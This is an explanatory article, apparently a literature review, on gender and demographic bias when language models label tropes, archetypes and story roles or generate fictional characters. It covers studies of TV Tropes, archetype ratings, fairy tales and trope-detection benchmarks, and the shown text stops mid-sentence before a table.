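# Gender and demographic bias when language models label and describe fictional characters

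## Tropes, stereotypes and the two tasks models perform

Large language models are programs that learn from huge collections of text how to continue or answer a text. Researchers use them to identify types of character in plot summaries, while parents, teachers and game writers use them to invent characters or whole stories. Gender can distort the results of either task. A model might label a kidnapped woman a damsel in distress but a kidnapped man in the same plot a hero, or it might make nearly every engineer it invents a man.

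The vocabulary for discussing this comes partly from literary study and partly from social psychology, and researchers use some of the words loosely, "bias" most of all. An invented character sketch helps to keep them apart:

> Dr Ruth Hallam has spent eleven years building a machine that predicts earthquakes, and she forgets to eat while it is running. A mining company that wants the machine locks her in a disused pumping station. Her assistant finds her two days later by following the sound of her tapping on the water pipes.

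### Tropes, archetypes and story roles

A trope is a storytelling convention that recurs often enough for an audience to recognise it at once. The best-known catalogue is TV Tropes, a wiki that volunteers have been writing since 2004. Its contributors count plot tricks, narrative structures and character types as tropes, and call a trope a "cliché" when it is so intrusive that it distracts the viewer. The Poetry Foundation's glossary includes the damsel in distress, the love triangle and the madwoman in the attic among its examples. *Situation and Behavior Understanding by Trope Detection on Films* (Chang, Su and colleagues, 2021) describes a trope as a shortcut that lets storytellers convey an idea without spelling out the details. It sorts tropes into character traits, interactions between roles (such as a villain's brief moment of kindness), situations, and devices that steer the storyline.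 Questions about gender arise mostly where the trope is a type of character. Hallam fits at least two such types. She is an absent-minded professor because she forgets to eat, and a damsel in distress because she is a captive whom somebody else finds.

On each page of the wiki, volunteers describe a trope and list examples of it. For *Analyzing Gender Bias within Narrative Tropes*, Gala, Khursheed and colleagues (2020) collected about 30,000 tropes and 1.9 million examples from the wiki. They point out that a trope can be gendered by its definition or by how people use it. A damsel is a young woman by definition. An evil genius can be any gender, but most of the examples on the site are men.

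An archetype, such as the hero or the outcast, is broader than a trope. The modern concept comes from the psychologist Carl Jung, though its roots go back to the character types of the Greek philosopher Theophrastus. *Archetypes and gender in fiction* (Beauregard, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) derives archetypes from ratings instead of a theory of the psyche. Users of an online personality quiz scored 2,000 characters on 464 scales, each running between two opposed traits such as "wild" and "tame". Many of these scales overlap, because people who rate a character as powerful tend to rate the character as capable and purposeful too. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, finds the few combinations of traits that account for most of the differences between characters. The researchers settled on six and named both ends of each: Fool and Hero, Angel and Demon, Traditionalist and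 Adventurer, Lone Wolf and Diva, Outcast and Sophisticate, Brute and Geek. A character therefore has a position on six combined scales instead of a single label. Hallam would probably sit towards Geek, and some way towards Hero.

A story role is what a character does in the plot, whatever their personality. The folklorist Vladimir Propp drew up the classic list for folktales, which Groza and Corde (2015), in *Information retrieval in folktales using natural language processing*, turned into a form that software can reason with. The roles are a hero, a villain, a dispatcher who sends the hero off, a donor who prepares the hero, a helper, a false hero who tries to steal the reward, and a "princess or prize". Soares de Lima, Casanova and Furtado (2026), in *Revisiting Northrop Frye's Four Myths Theory with Large Language Models*, use four roles: a protagonist, a mentor who guides them, an antagonist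 who opposes them and a companion who inspires them. They rename these roles for each genre, and some of the new names are gendered, such as "witty damsel in love" for the companion in a comedy.

Hallam's role depends on whose story it is. If the book follows her, she is the protagonist. If it follows the assistant through two days of searching, the same events make her Propp's princess or prize. Three sentences are not enough to decide, and undecided cases like this are where a character's gender could affect a model's answer.

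### Stereotypes, agency and communion

A trope belongs to stories, whereas a stereotype is a belief about real people. Hentschel, Heilman and Peus (2019), in *The Multiple Dimensions of Gender Stereotypes*, define gender stereotypes as generalisations about what men and women are like. *Mapping gender stereotypes* adds that such beliefs are rigid and exaggerated. One explanation, social role theory, is that people observe the division of labour, with women doing most of the caring work and men doing more of the competitive work, and conclude that this is what women and men are like. Some tropes make sense to an audience only because it already holds a stereotype. For example, an audience accepts a helpless princess more readily if it thinks of women as helpless.

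Psychologists describe much of these stereotypes with two dimensions, agency and communion, terms that David Bakan introduced. Agency covers the qualities people need to reach goals, and communion covers those they need to form and keep relationships. *Facets of the Fundamental Content Dimensions* (Abele, Hauke and colleagues, 2016) splits each dimension in two. Agency consists of assertiveness, which is closer to motivation, as in being ambitious, and competence, which is closer to ability, as in being capable. Communion consists of warmth, as in being friendly, and morality, as in being fair. In the traditional stereotype, men are more agentic and women are more communal.

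Agency and communion are separate scales, so a stereotype can flatter a group on one while belittling it on the other. Hallam's sketch is nearly all agency, with almost no communion, because it shows her building, persisting and signaling for help. Having her also worry about the villages on the fault line would add communion without reducing her agency, but replacing her work on the pipes with that worry would trade one for the other.

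Definitions differ on whether a flattering generalisation is a stereotype. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) restricts the term to negative generalisations about a group. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) includes positive and neutral ones, because praise can also keep a group in a fixed social role. The wider definition seems more useful for fiction, because it covers patterns that are worth knowing about even though they insult nobody, such as a model making every woman it invents kind and patient.

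### Labelling and generation

In a labelling task, which computer scientists call classification, a model assigns a trope, archetype or role to a text, usually from a fixed list. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?*, distinguish this from generation, in which the model writes freely. Chang and colleagues' film task is a typical labelling task: a system reads a plot synopsis and identifies which of 95 tropes occur in the film. This takes more than spotting keywords. In one of their examples, Batman flies away from the city, and the system has to infer that he left to save it in order to label this a "Heroic Sacrifice". When a synopsis leaves motives unstated, as synopses often do, a model can fall back on what is usual in its training text, which may differ for women and men.

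In a generation task, the model creates a character from a request that leaves nearly every detail open. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) uses a prompt for a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have a certain occupation. The prompt gives no gender, but the story will usually need a "he" or a "she" within a sentence or two. In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) use prompts that ask for a bedtime story for a daughter or for a son, with the other details held fixed. Neither word indicates whether the child prefers astronomy or animals. Someone who wanted a character like Hallam could likewise ask for "an earthquake scientist" and see which gender the model chose, or ask for "a female earthquake scientist" and see what other details it added.

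Labelling can use gender to guess a type, and generation can use a type or a job to guess gender. Both guesses draw on the same association. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the characters in a body of fiction are men, and that men make up four in five of its evil geniuses. Bayes' rule, which turns a probability around, then gives

P(evil genius | man) / P(evil genius | woman) = [P(man | evil genius) / P(woman | evil genius)] × [P(woman) / P(man)] = (0.8 / 0.2) × (0.5 / 0.5) = 4.

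A labeller that followed these frequencies would be four times as likely to label a man an evil genius as to label a woman one, before it used any details of the plot. A generator that followed them, if asked for an evil genius, would write a man four times out of five. Real models don't follow the frequencies this exactly. Later training may also change how a model writes stories without changing how it labels characters, so a good result on one task is weak evidence about the other.

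Relying on frequencies can be reasonable. Hentschel and colleagues note that stereotypes help people simplify what they see and make predictions, but also lead them to misjudge individuals who do not match. The same holds for a labeller. If it has only a name and a job, a guess from base rates may be the best available. But Hallam's sketch also mentions the forgotten meals and the tapping on the pipes, and a labeller that ignored these details in favour of her gender would give a worse reading of the text.

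### Four things called bias

Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found the word attached to very different behaviours, even in papers on the same task. Many of the papers never explained who would suffer from the behaviour, or how. With fictional characters, at least four different findings go by the name of bias (the figures are again invented):

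- Error rates differ between groups: a model finds the right trope for 80 of 100 male characters and for 65 of 100 female ones.
- The label changes when only the gender changes: Dr Ruth Hallam comes back as a damsel in distress and Dr Martin Hallam as an absent-minded professor.
- Representation shares, meaning the proportions of generated characters who belong to each group, are skewed: of 100 earthquake scientists that a model invents, 85 are men.
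- Descriptions follow stereotypes: the invented women are gentle and anxious, the invented men stubborn and brilliant.

Gallegos and colleagues give formal conditions that correspond roughly to these, and each requires a choice. The condition for error rates is group fairness, |M(women) − M(men)| ≤ ε, where M is a measure such as accuracy and ε is the largest gap the researcher will accept. The gap in the example is 0.15, which counts as bias only if ε is smaller. The second finding violates invariance, the condition that the output should be the same for a text and for its counterpart with the other gender. This is easy to check for labels, but two stories will differ at least in their pronouns, so a researcher must first decide what counts as "the same".

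The difficulty with shares is choosing a standard to compare them against. The survey's standard of equal neutral associations requires words for women and words for men to be equally likely in a neutral context, which here means about 50 scientists of each gender. The model could also be compared with the real proportion of women among seismologists, and different models would pass under each standard. Descriptions raise a similar choice. One standard requires a word like "brilliant" to be as likely for a woman as for a man. Another only requires the model to match some reference collection of texts, and if that collection is existing fiction, a model that copies its stereotypes will pass.

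The four findings also do not always occur together. A labeller might mislabel too many women as victims and too many men as villains, yet be wrong equally often about both genders. Comparing error rates would miss this bias, but swapping the characters' genders would reveal it. A labeller that ignored gender could still do worse on female characters if synopses gave them fewer lines. And a generator could write fifty women and fifty men but make all the women gentle and anxious.

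### When a gendered label is correct

A gendered trope can still be the correct label. If a young woman in a novel waits in a tower until a knight arrives, "damsel in distress" describes her accurately, and anything objectionable comes from the novel. A model that avoided the label because it might offend would be less accurate and less useful to anyone studying how often fiction treats women this way.

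Swapping genders needs care for the same reason. If the woman in the tower becomes a man, the model should drop the label "damsel", because a damsel is by definition a woman, and dropping it shows correct use of the word. "Absent-minded professor" and "evil genius" are better tests because their definitions leave gender open. In Hallam's case, both "damsel in distress" and "absent-minded professor" are defensible. It would be suspicious if a model based its label on the captivity when the scientist was a woman and on the forgotten meals when the scientist was a man.

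When a model generates a story, its output cannot be justified by the text in this way, because there is no earlier text to be faithful to. The user may have asked for a damsel, and even if not, one story about a rescued princess is not evidence of bias. Only a pattern across many stories could be. Muthukumarana and colleagues separate three claims that such a pattern might support: that the stories vary with gender, that they vary in the direction of a stereotype, and that they restrict what girls or boys see characters like themselves doing. They argue that the third claim requires examining how the portrayals function in the stories, not just counting words.

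### Representational harm

Bias in how models portray characters is usually called representational harm. Blodgett and colleagues use the term for cases in which a system shows some social groups in a less favourable light than others, demeans them, or fails to recognise that they exist. They contrast it with allocational harm, in which a system unfairly distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs. A biased story does not do this directly. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) notes that representational harms often contribute to allocational ones, but Blodgett and colleagues want researchers to take them seriously in their own right, not only as a possible cause of unfair hiring.

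Bias can also take the form of absence. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026) distinguishes omitting a group altogether from erasing what is distinctive about it by giving it the features of a dominant group. If a model invented a hundred scientists and none were women, that would be omission. The paper also argues that such harms have become more prominent with generative AI, because earlier high-stakes systems mostly sorted people for jobs, credit or housing and produced little for people to read or look at.

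Accounts differ on what must happen for harm to occur. Corvi and colleagues separate a system's behaviour, such as producing a stereotyping sentence, from its effects in the world. The effect that matters most to them is the entrenchment of a harmful social hierarchy. They hold that this happens when the system produces the text, because the text reproduces the hierarchy whether or not it changes anyone's mind. Changes in what readers believe or feel are further effects, which may follow at once or much later. Anyone who counts only those further effects as harm will want evidence about readers, which a tally of characters cannot provide.

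## Gender in trope catalogues and role schemes

A model that labels a character selects from labels that people invented and have already applied to thousands of female and male characters. Many of these labels lean towards one gender. Gala and colleagues measured the extent of this lean on the wiki TV Tropes. Their result matters beyond the wiki because researchers have since used its labels to build datasets for testing models.

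### Scoring 30,000 tropes

Gala and colleagues' examples come from about 40,000 films, television shows and books. The researchers skipped web comics and video games because they wanted works they could match with ratings on the film and television database IMDb or author pages on the readers' site Goodreads. For each trope, they joined the description and all the examples into one document, then counted the words in it that appear on a list of 222 male-female pairs, such as "his" and "her" or "actor" and "actress".

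If a document has f female words and m male words, the female share is r = f / (f + m). Across the whole wiki this share is 0.32, so male words outnumber female ones by about two to one. The researchers divided each trope's share by that figure, and then worked out how many standard deviations the result lies from the average trope:

d = r / 0.32

g = (d − average of d) / (standard deviation of d)

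The genderedness score, g, runs from −1.84 at the male end to 4.02 at the female end. Gala and colleagues call a trope highly gendered if its score is above 1 or below −1.

The wiki has 108 male examples of the evil genius and 15 female ones. If the gendered words on the trope's page divide in the same way, r = 15/123 ≈ 0.12 and d ≈ 0.38. The last step needs the average and standard deviation of d. Both can be calculated from the lowest and highest scores if the lowest-scoring trope has no female words and the highest-scoring one has no male words, which is a fair assumption with so many tropes. This gives g ≈ 5.86r − 1.84, or −1.1 for the evil genius. The published score is −1.3, which corresponds to about 9% female words, so the words on the page probably lean towards men a little more than the characters do.

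Under the same formula, a trope is neutral, with a score of zero, if about 31% of its gendered words are female, roughly the same share as in the rest of the wiki. A trope with equal numbers of female and male words scores about 1.1, which is enough to make it "highly gendered".

### What leans towards women and what towards men

The strongly female tropes that Gala and colleagues list include Ms. Fanservice (3.4), a character who is there to be looked at, Damsel in Distress (2.7), Hot Scientist (2.2) and Ditzy Secretary (2.0). Their male list has Motivated by Fear (−1.8), Robot War (−1.6), Cure for Cancer (−1.5), Evil Genius (−1.3) and Grand Finale (−1.2). All the female examples are types of person, while most of the male ones are motives, plots or plot devices. The researchers picked these examples, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it fits their findings on subject matter.

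A topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, produced 75 topics from equal numbers of strongly male and strongly female tropes. Of these topics, 45 leaned male and 30 leaned female. The most male topics concerned spaceships and weapons, physical strength, religion, skill and genius, and money. The most female ones concerned marriage, beauty, nudity, babies and food. Some tropes were also gendered even though their titles don't mention gender. Tropes with "genius" or "boss" in the title leaned heavily male. Among the "evil" tropes, the male-leaning ones covered armies, corporations and necessary evils, while the female-leaning ones, such as Evil Is Sexy, were mostly about sex.

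The link between gendered tropes and popularity is weaker. Gala and colleagues sorted films and shows into three bands by IMDb rating and trained a simple classifier to predict the band from the tropes alone. It was right 55% of the time, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common band. Tropes in low-rated titles were more strongly gendered, with gender scores an average of 0.73 from zero, compared with 0.49 for high-rated titles. Alpha Bitch and Shower Scene predicted a low rating, but Cooking Stories, which also leans female, predicted a high one, so a female lean does not in itself go with poor ratings. Genre could explain part of the pattern, since horror leans female in this catalogue and the classifier did not take genre into account. The researchers also warn that some of the same people may rate films on IMDb and edit the wiki.

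Gala and colleagues predicted the gender of 2,521 authors from the tropes in their books and were right 71% of the time, only a little better than the 64% they would get by always guessing the majority gender. The fifty tropes most typical of women writers had an average score of 0.89, and the fifty most typical of men averaged 0.04. These scores correspond to roughly 47% and 32% female words, so the women's typical tropes are close to an even balance and the men's match the wiki's two-to-one ratio. The team also concludes that men use a narrower and more stereotypical set of female tropes, but this rests on only two tropes that predicted a male author, Undressing the Unconscious and First Girl Wins, compared with eighteen that predicted a woman.

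### What the word counts miss

These findings describe a catalogue, and fiction as a whole might look different. Volunteers chose which works to include and how to describe them. Of 256 contributors whose profiles gave an age and gender, 64% were male and the median age was 20.

The counts also reflect the words around a trope rather than the gender of the characters who embody it. Damsel in Distress scores 2.7, or a female share of about 77%. If the damsel is always a woman, many of the remaining words presumably refer to the men who capture and rescue her. Similarly, a trope about a man's love life can score as female because its page is full of "she" and "her". A name alone, such as Hannibal Lecter, adds to neither the male nor the female count. Contributors may also skew the counts by using "he" for people in general, or by writing "female boss" but plain "boss" for a man.

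Gala and colleagues tested the word lists on 150 random examples they had labelled by hand. The lists were right about 85% of the examples they marked as male and 72% of those they marked as female. Only 23 of the 150 were actually female, so the second figure is a rough estimate. These problems are unlikely to make Ms. Fanservice score as a male trope, but they make small differences between scores hard to interpret.

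### Heroic women and masculine women

Audience ratings avoid some of these problems because people rate a character rather than a page. Beauregard and colleagues had more than 72 million ratings of their 2,000 characters from 341 stories. They took each character's gender from the pronouns used on Wikipedia, IMDb and the fan encyclopedia Fandom, and counted 782 women, 1,217 men and one character with no gender, the creature from *Alien*. They then compared the women and men on each of the six archetype pairs they had derived from the 464 trait scales. A positive number means the typical character lies towards the second name in the pair.

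| Archetype pair | Median, female characters | Median, male characters |
|---|---|---|
| Fool to Hero | 2.09 | 1.41 |
| Angel to Demon | towards Angel | slightly towards Demon |
| Traditionalist to Adventurer | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Lone Wolf to Diva | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Outcast to Sophisticate | −0.11 | −0.66 |
| Brute to Geek | 0.02 | −0.23 |

The distributions for women and men differ significantly on all six pairs, though with this many characters even a small gap can be significant. The largest gap for which there are figures is on the first pair, where women score closer to Hero than men do, contrary to the stereotype. Hero here means powerful, capable, purposeful and intelligent, and Fool means weak, incompetent, lazy and stupid. Both medians are well on the Hero side, so male characters tend towards Fool, as Beauregard and colleagues describe them, only in comparison with women.

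One of the 464 scales runs from masculine to feminine. Among the female characters, those nearer the Hero end also got more masculine ratings, and the same was true among the male characters. The researchers give Violet Baudelaire from *A Series of Unfortunate Events* and Hermione Granger from *Harry Potter* as female examples.

These findings are compatible because one compares women with men and the other compares women with each other. Hallam, the earthquake scientist, is capable and purposeful, so adding her to the data would probably raise the women's average Hero score. She would probably also be rated more masculine than most of the other women but more feminine than a typical man. The women can therefore be more heroic than the men on average, even though the more heroic women tend to be rated more masculine than the other women.

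The reason competence goes with masculinity is harder to establish. Writers may give capable women a masculine manner. Beauregard and colleagues cite the film scholar Carol Clover, who noticed that the "final girl", the last survivor in a slasher film, tends to be masculine in dress, behaviour and sometimes name. Alternatively, the people filling in the quiz may think of competence as masculine and so rate a capable woman as more masculine however she dresses. Ratings alone cannot separate these explanations, because the same public judged both traits.

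The data also don't show why women score higher on Hero. Stories may cast more men as comic incompetents, which would suggest that male characters are allowed a wider range. Repeated samples of 500 characters of each gender also point to a wider range for men, since the women consistently varied less across the full set of traits. For the last pair in the table, men closer to Geek were rated more feminine and women closer to Geek were rated more masculine, so raters seem to see a clever, awkward character of either gender as atypical of that gender.

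The raters were online volunteers, and the characters come mostly from Western, English-language film and television. The figures therefore reflect how those fans see those characters rather than gender in fiction generally, but these views are probably close to what appears in the text about popular culture used to train language models.

### Schemes that assume a male lead

Tropes and ratings describe existing characters. Critics and writing teachers also use schemes that define a story's roles in advance, and several of these assume that the central character is a man. Propp's scheme, for example, includes a "princess or prize" role.

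The gender imbalance in Jung's scheme is less obvious because the scheme looks symmetrical. He held that a man has an unconscious feminine side, the anima, and a woman an unconscious masculine side, the animus. But he wrote much more about the anima, and their stages differ. A man's anima develops from Eve, the object of desire, through Helen of Troy and the Virgin Mary to Sophia, or wisdom. A woman's animus begins as a strongman like Tarzan, then becomes a man of action, a professor or clergyman, and finally a spiritual guide. A critic who reads a female character as an anima figure treats her as a stage in a man's development and pays little attention to what she wants for herself.

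Joseph Campbell drew on Jung for the Hero's Journey, which he set out in *The Hero with a Thousand Faces* (1949) and which screenwriters still use as a template. A hero leaves home, survives a series of trials, wins some treasure or knowledge (the "boon") and brings it back to his community. Campbell divided this journey into seventeen stages, and some of their names, such as "Woman as the Temptress" and "Atonement with the Father", show that he had a male hero in mind. He did not mean every name literally, since the temptation need not be a woman. He also allowed for a female adventurer, but at the stage where a hero would meet a goddess, she becomes fit to be the consort of a god. In some old stories, a woman does make the whole journey. Psyche, in the Roman tale, completes four supposedly impossible tasks to win back Cupid. The folklorist Barre Toelken objected that Campbell had made his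 pattern look universal by leaving out the stories that did not fit it.

Maureen Murdock, a Jungian therapist and a student of Campbell's work, published an alternative in 1990, after developing it with women in therapy. As Murdock (2016), in *The Heroine’s Journey*, recalls, Campbell's response in an interview was that "Women don't need to make the journey", because a woman is already the place that everyone else is trying to reach. Murdock thought this might hold for myths but not for the lives of contemporary women. Her heroine succeeds on men's terms and then discovers that this was the wrong prize. Heroine Journeys' *Maureen Murdock’s Heroine’s Journey Arc* sets the model out in ten stages and notes that the hero's story typically ends at the fourth, the moment of success. The main differences are these:

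| Step | Hero's Journey | Heroine's Journey |
|---|---|---|
| Departure | A call to adventure draws him out of ordinary life | She turns away from the feminine, often from her mother or an expected role |
| Help | A supernatural guide assists him | She identifies with the masculine world and finds allies there |
| Trials | He faces adversaries and temptation | She faces similar tests, and must also overcome beliefs about dependency, female inferiority and romantic love |
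| Success | He wins the boon | She succeeds, then finds the success empty |
| Descent | It comes early, in the "belly of the whale" | It comes after success, as grief and loss of direction |
| Parent | He makes peace with the father | She heals the split between mother and daughter |
| Marriage | He unites with a goddess | She unites the masculine and feminine sides of herself |
| Ending | He returns with something for his community | She returns to the values she had rejected and sees them differently |

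The gender of the lead does not decide which journey a story follows, so a reader or model that chooses between the schemes by the lead's pronouns is misusing both. Hallam's story is a Hero's Journey if her machine works, the villages are saved and the book ends there. It becomes Murdock's heroine's journey if she stands on the podium wondering what the eleven years were for, and the second half of the book is about finding out. Heroine Journeys treats Ta-Nehisi Coates's novel *The Water Dancer* as ultimately a heroine's journey, although its protagonist is a man.

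Murdock's scheme allows for a female lead but keeps a traditional division of qualities. Nurturing, intuition and emotional expressiveness count as feminine, while the drive for power and the language of analysis count as masculine. This is close to the stereotype of communal women and agentic men, but Murdock wants everyone to have both sets of qualities. Neither her scheme nor Campbell's shows how often stories follow it, because Campbell worked from myths he had selected and Murdock from her patients.

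### Who does what in fairy tales

Two teams have counted what women and men do in older stories. In *Are Fairy Tales Fair?*, Toro Isaza, Xu and colleagues (2023) used software to analyse 278 tales from Project Gutenberg, a free library of digitised books. The software identified the main characters and their genders, collected the verbs attached to each one, and recorded whether the character performed or received the action. Male characters accounted for 69% of the 33,577 events it found.

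Men have more than twice as many events as women overall, which would skew every comparison of raw counts towards men, so the researchers used odds ratios. An odds ratio of 3 towards women means that the odds of an event being, for example, cooking are three times as high for a female character's events as for a male character's. About a quarter of the 257 combinations of event and role they tested showed a significant difference, compared with the roughly one in twenty expected by chance alone.

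Many of the differences were expected. Women's odds were 5.0 times as high as men's for grooming, 3.9 times for cleaning and 2.9 times for cooking, while men's were 6.6 times as high as women's for killing. Other results are less familiar. Men failed more often (odds ratio 11.0) and helped others more often, usually a parent or somebody on a quest. Women more often frightened others (5.6) and disobeyed (6.7), as in the many tales where a daughter defies her parents. Contrary to the stereotype of the captive damsel, men were also far more likely to be tied up or trapped (10.2) and to be hurt (6.7). However, the software analysed each verb separately, so it would miss a kidnapping described as picking someone up and running away.

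Some of these ratios depend on very few events. The whole collection has only 14 battle events and 21 acts of disobedience, and the plausible range for the disobedience ratio runs from 2.2 to 24.4. The ratios for killing, with 273 events, and domestic work, with 536, are much more reliable. The results on the order of events are also fragile, because three quarters of the event pairs in the analysis occur eleven times or fewer. In one of these results, cleaning was 12.4 times as likely for women as for men to come before gaining or losing a possession.

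*A Moral- and Event- Centric Inspection of Gender Bias in Fairy Tales* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2022) found a similar division in 624 tales with 4,405 male characters and 2,125 female ones. Spinning, combing, baking and lamenting were among the verbs most typical of women, and shooting, hitting, judging and appointing among those most typical of men. "Marry" occurs 195 times with female characters and 223 times with male ones, which makes it about 1.8 times as frequent for women relative to the number of characters of each gender. Both teams took their tales from Project Gutenberg and they share an author, so the two studies are not fully independent.

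Zhou and colleagues also report that women weep and men kill before they marry. However, "kill" is not among the five verbs they list as most typical of men before marriage, which are "know", "say", "get", "come" and "read".

Their other measure was a dictionary that scores words for moral themes. Words near female characters had more to do with care, loyalty and sanctity, and words near male characters with fairness and authority. These differences are statistically significant but tiny. The average care score was 0.111 for women and 0.109 for men. When the researchers scored only the event words, loyalty was the only theme that still differed in how often it came up. The moral contrast in these tales seems to come mostly from the nouns and adjectives around the characters, and much less from what the characters do.

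## How models assign tropes and roles, and how often they are right

Some labelling systems use a plot summary or a whole script, while others use a few quotations or just a title and a name. Researchers score a system by comparing its labels with an answer key. Many of these keys come from TV Tropes, the wiki whose gendered labels Gala and colleagues measured. A high score shows that a system agrees with the key, but it may not show that the system interprets women and men equally well.

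### Early tests on film characters, 2013 to 2023

In *Learning Latent Personas of Film Characters*, Bamman, O'Connor and Smith (2013) created a set of labelled characters that later researchers reused. They collected 42,306 film plot summaries from Wikipedia, with a median length of about 176 words. For each character, they used software to extract verbs for what the character does, verbs for what others do to the character, and descriptive words. For a villain, these might be "strangle", "arrest" and "evil", respectively.

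The program sorted the characters into 25, 50 or 100 groups with similar words, without using a list of tropes. The researchers then checked whether characters with the same trope landed in the same group. They used 72 character types from TV Tropes, including the hardboiled detective, the klutz and the surfer dude, and 501 characters whom the wiki's users had given as examples.

One version of the program used only the words. Another also had the film's genre and the actor's gender and age, which it turned into an expectation before it considered anything the character did. In simplified form:

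P(type | facts, words) ∝ P(type | facts) × P(words | type)

The "facts" here are genre, gender and age, so a 25-year-old man in an action film starts out more likely to be an action hero than to be a valley girl.

To compare the versions, the researchers matched each trope to the group that held most of its characters, then calculated the percentage of all characters who were in their trope's group. With 50 groups and 50 classes of words, the figure was 39.1% with the extra facts and 31.5% without them. The version with the facts scored higher at every size they tried, although a second measure showed no significant difference. Bamman and colleagues did not test gender separately from age and genre, so gender's own contribution is unknown.

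An expectation of this kind can decide the label when the text is short. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a few lines about a scientist favour "absent-minded professor" over "hot scientist" by two to one, but that hot scientists outnumber absent-minded professors by five to one among women in the training data, and the reverse is true among men. If the character is a woman, the combined odds are 5 × 1/2, or 2.5 to one, in favour of "hot scientist". If the character is a man, they are 5 × 2, or ten to one, in favour of "absent-minded professor". A longer text that favoured "absent-minded professor" by twenty to one would outweigh the expectation, and both characters would get that label.

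Chu, Vijayaraghavan and Roy (2018), in *Learning Personas from Dialogue with Attentive Memory Networks*, trained a neural network to assign a character one of the 72 tropes, based on film quotations that users had posted on IMDb. They trained it on 13,874 quotations. Its accuracy rose from 28.6% with one quotation to 63.0% with eight. Adding the wiki's description of each trope raised this to 67.8%. The best version used the descriptions and 32 quotations and reached 75.0%.

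This probably overstates how well the network would do on an unfamiliar character. Chu and colleagues drew each batch of quotations from all those they had for a trope, so one batch could mix several characters. Some tropes also had only one character, so if that character appeared in the test, the network must have trained on other lines from the same character.

Ziems and colleagues dropped the training and simply prompted existing language models with a character's quotations. In one example, an inventor boasts about a bulletproof, stain-proof fabric and then complains about the dry-cleaning bill, and the right answer is "absent-minded professor". They scored the models with F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's labels that are right) with recall (the share of the right labels that it finds):

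F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-4 had an average F1 across tropes of 44.9 out of 100, GPT-3.5 scored 36.9, and the best open model, FLAN-UL2, scored 28.6. FLAN-UL2's score fell to 27.3 with three solved examples in the prompt and 24.6 with five. The test had only 114 items, fewer than two per trope, so a few lucky guesses could move a score noticeably. These figures are not comparable with the 75% from the trained network because the items and the scoring differ.

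### Tropes in film synopses

TiMoS, the film task from Chang and colleagues, is a larger test, with 5,623 synopses and 95 tropes. They started with the 144 most common tropes in their films and removed those that no synopsis could reveal, such as a director's cameo. The synopses are much longer than the Wikipedia summaries, with a median of over 900 words. A typical film has eight or nine of the tropes, and a system has to find all of them.

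The network the researchers built for this test got an F1 of 25.00, compared with 13.97 for random guessing. On a smaller sample of 40 synopses with ten candidate tropes each, people scored 64.87 and the network scored 27.48.

The human score is low partly because the wiki's contributors, whose labels formed the answer key, had mostly judged the film itself, whereas the people in the test had only the synopsis. When the researchers counted only the tropes for which people saw clear evidence, the human score was 49.77. It rose to 64.87 when they also counted tropes that people thought likely from common sense. For example, a reader might guess from a mention of a knife fight that somebody is beheaded. Correct guesses about what usually happens in a film therefore raise the score, including guesses based on stereotypes.

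Three years later, Su, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Narrative Reasoning Limits of Large Language Models*, gave TiMoS to the language models of the time. Their first prompt covered all 95 tropes at once. It contained:

- a role for the model, "trope tagger"
- the names of the 95 tropes
- a worked example
- the synopsis, with its sentences numbered
- an instruction to choose only from the list, and to pick several tropes if several were relevant

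The model also had to define each trope it chose, explain the choice and list the numbers of the sentences that supported it. GPT-4 scored 15.33 with this prompt and ChatGPT scored 13.19, so both performed close to chance.

The researchers then added a general explanation of tropes and a definition of each one to the prompt. ChatGPT's score fell from 13.19 to 9.93, with lower precision and recall. Su and colleagues do not consider this effect significant, and they point out that the model could already define tropes when asked. This may explain why descriptions helped the 2018 network, which had no earlier knowledge of tropes, but did not help ChatGPT. The 95 definitions also made the prompt very long, which may have lowered the score.

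GPT-4 did much better when the prompt cast it as a "trope detector" and asked it, one trope at a time, to answer yes or no to whether the trope was related to the synopsis. Its score rose to 27.1, slightly above the purpose-built network's. It found 44% of the tropes in the key, but only about one in five of its "yes" answers matched the key. The question's wording may partly explain the mismatches, because a trope can be related to a story without occurring in it. LLaMA-2, a small open model, answered "yes" to nearly everything and still scored 15.54, so a score in the mid-teens on this test is little evidence of skill.

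GPT-4 also relied heavily on surface cues. The trope "Kick the Dog" requires a character to do something cruel for no apparent gain. Su and colleagues took a passage that contained a cruel act but did not meet the no-gain condition, and inserted it into synopses that did not have the trope. GPT-4 wrongly reported the trope in 80% of 30 cases, and in 97% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. They also checked the reasoning behind 30 of its correct answers and found it unsound in 13. A model that reacts to isolated cues might also react to "she" or "princess", but Su and colleagues did not vary the characters' gender. All these models are several generations old, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

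### Six models and sixteen roles

Soares de Lima and colleagues tested more recent models on story roles. Each of their four basic roles, from protagonist to companion, has a different name in comedy, romance, tragedy and satire, making sixteen roles in all. "Romance" here includes heroic quests as well as love stories. They took the names from one representative work per genre: Molière's *Le Bourgeois Gentilhomme*, the *Ramayana*, *Macbeth* and *1984*.

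Each prompt contained only a title, a genre and four pairs of roles and characters, such as "hero: Rama", not the story itself. For each pair, the model gave a yes or no answer on whether the character was the main one in that role, with two or three sentences of reasoning. The works were well known, so the test depended on what the models had learned about them in training.

The researchers drew 160 pairs they considered right from 40 works. They also created 30 wrong pairs from 20 of those works by swapping two characters' roles or giving a minor character a major role. In *Hamlet*, for example, the courtier Rosencrantz replaced Ophelia as the "ill-fated partner". Six models judged every pair, making 1,140 judgements in total.

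The models accepted 731 of the 960 right pairs they were given (76.1%) and rejected 160 of the 180 wrong ones (88.9%). Balanced accuracy, the average of these two rates, was 82.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers report the same figure in their abstract, but the summary row of their results table has 81.4%, which does not match the individual models' scores. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest balanced accuracy, at 85.3%, and DeepSeek R1 had the lowest, at 79.9%.

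The differences between roles were much larger than the differences between models. Protagonists were easy and some companions were very hard:

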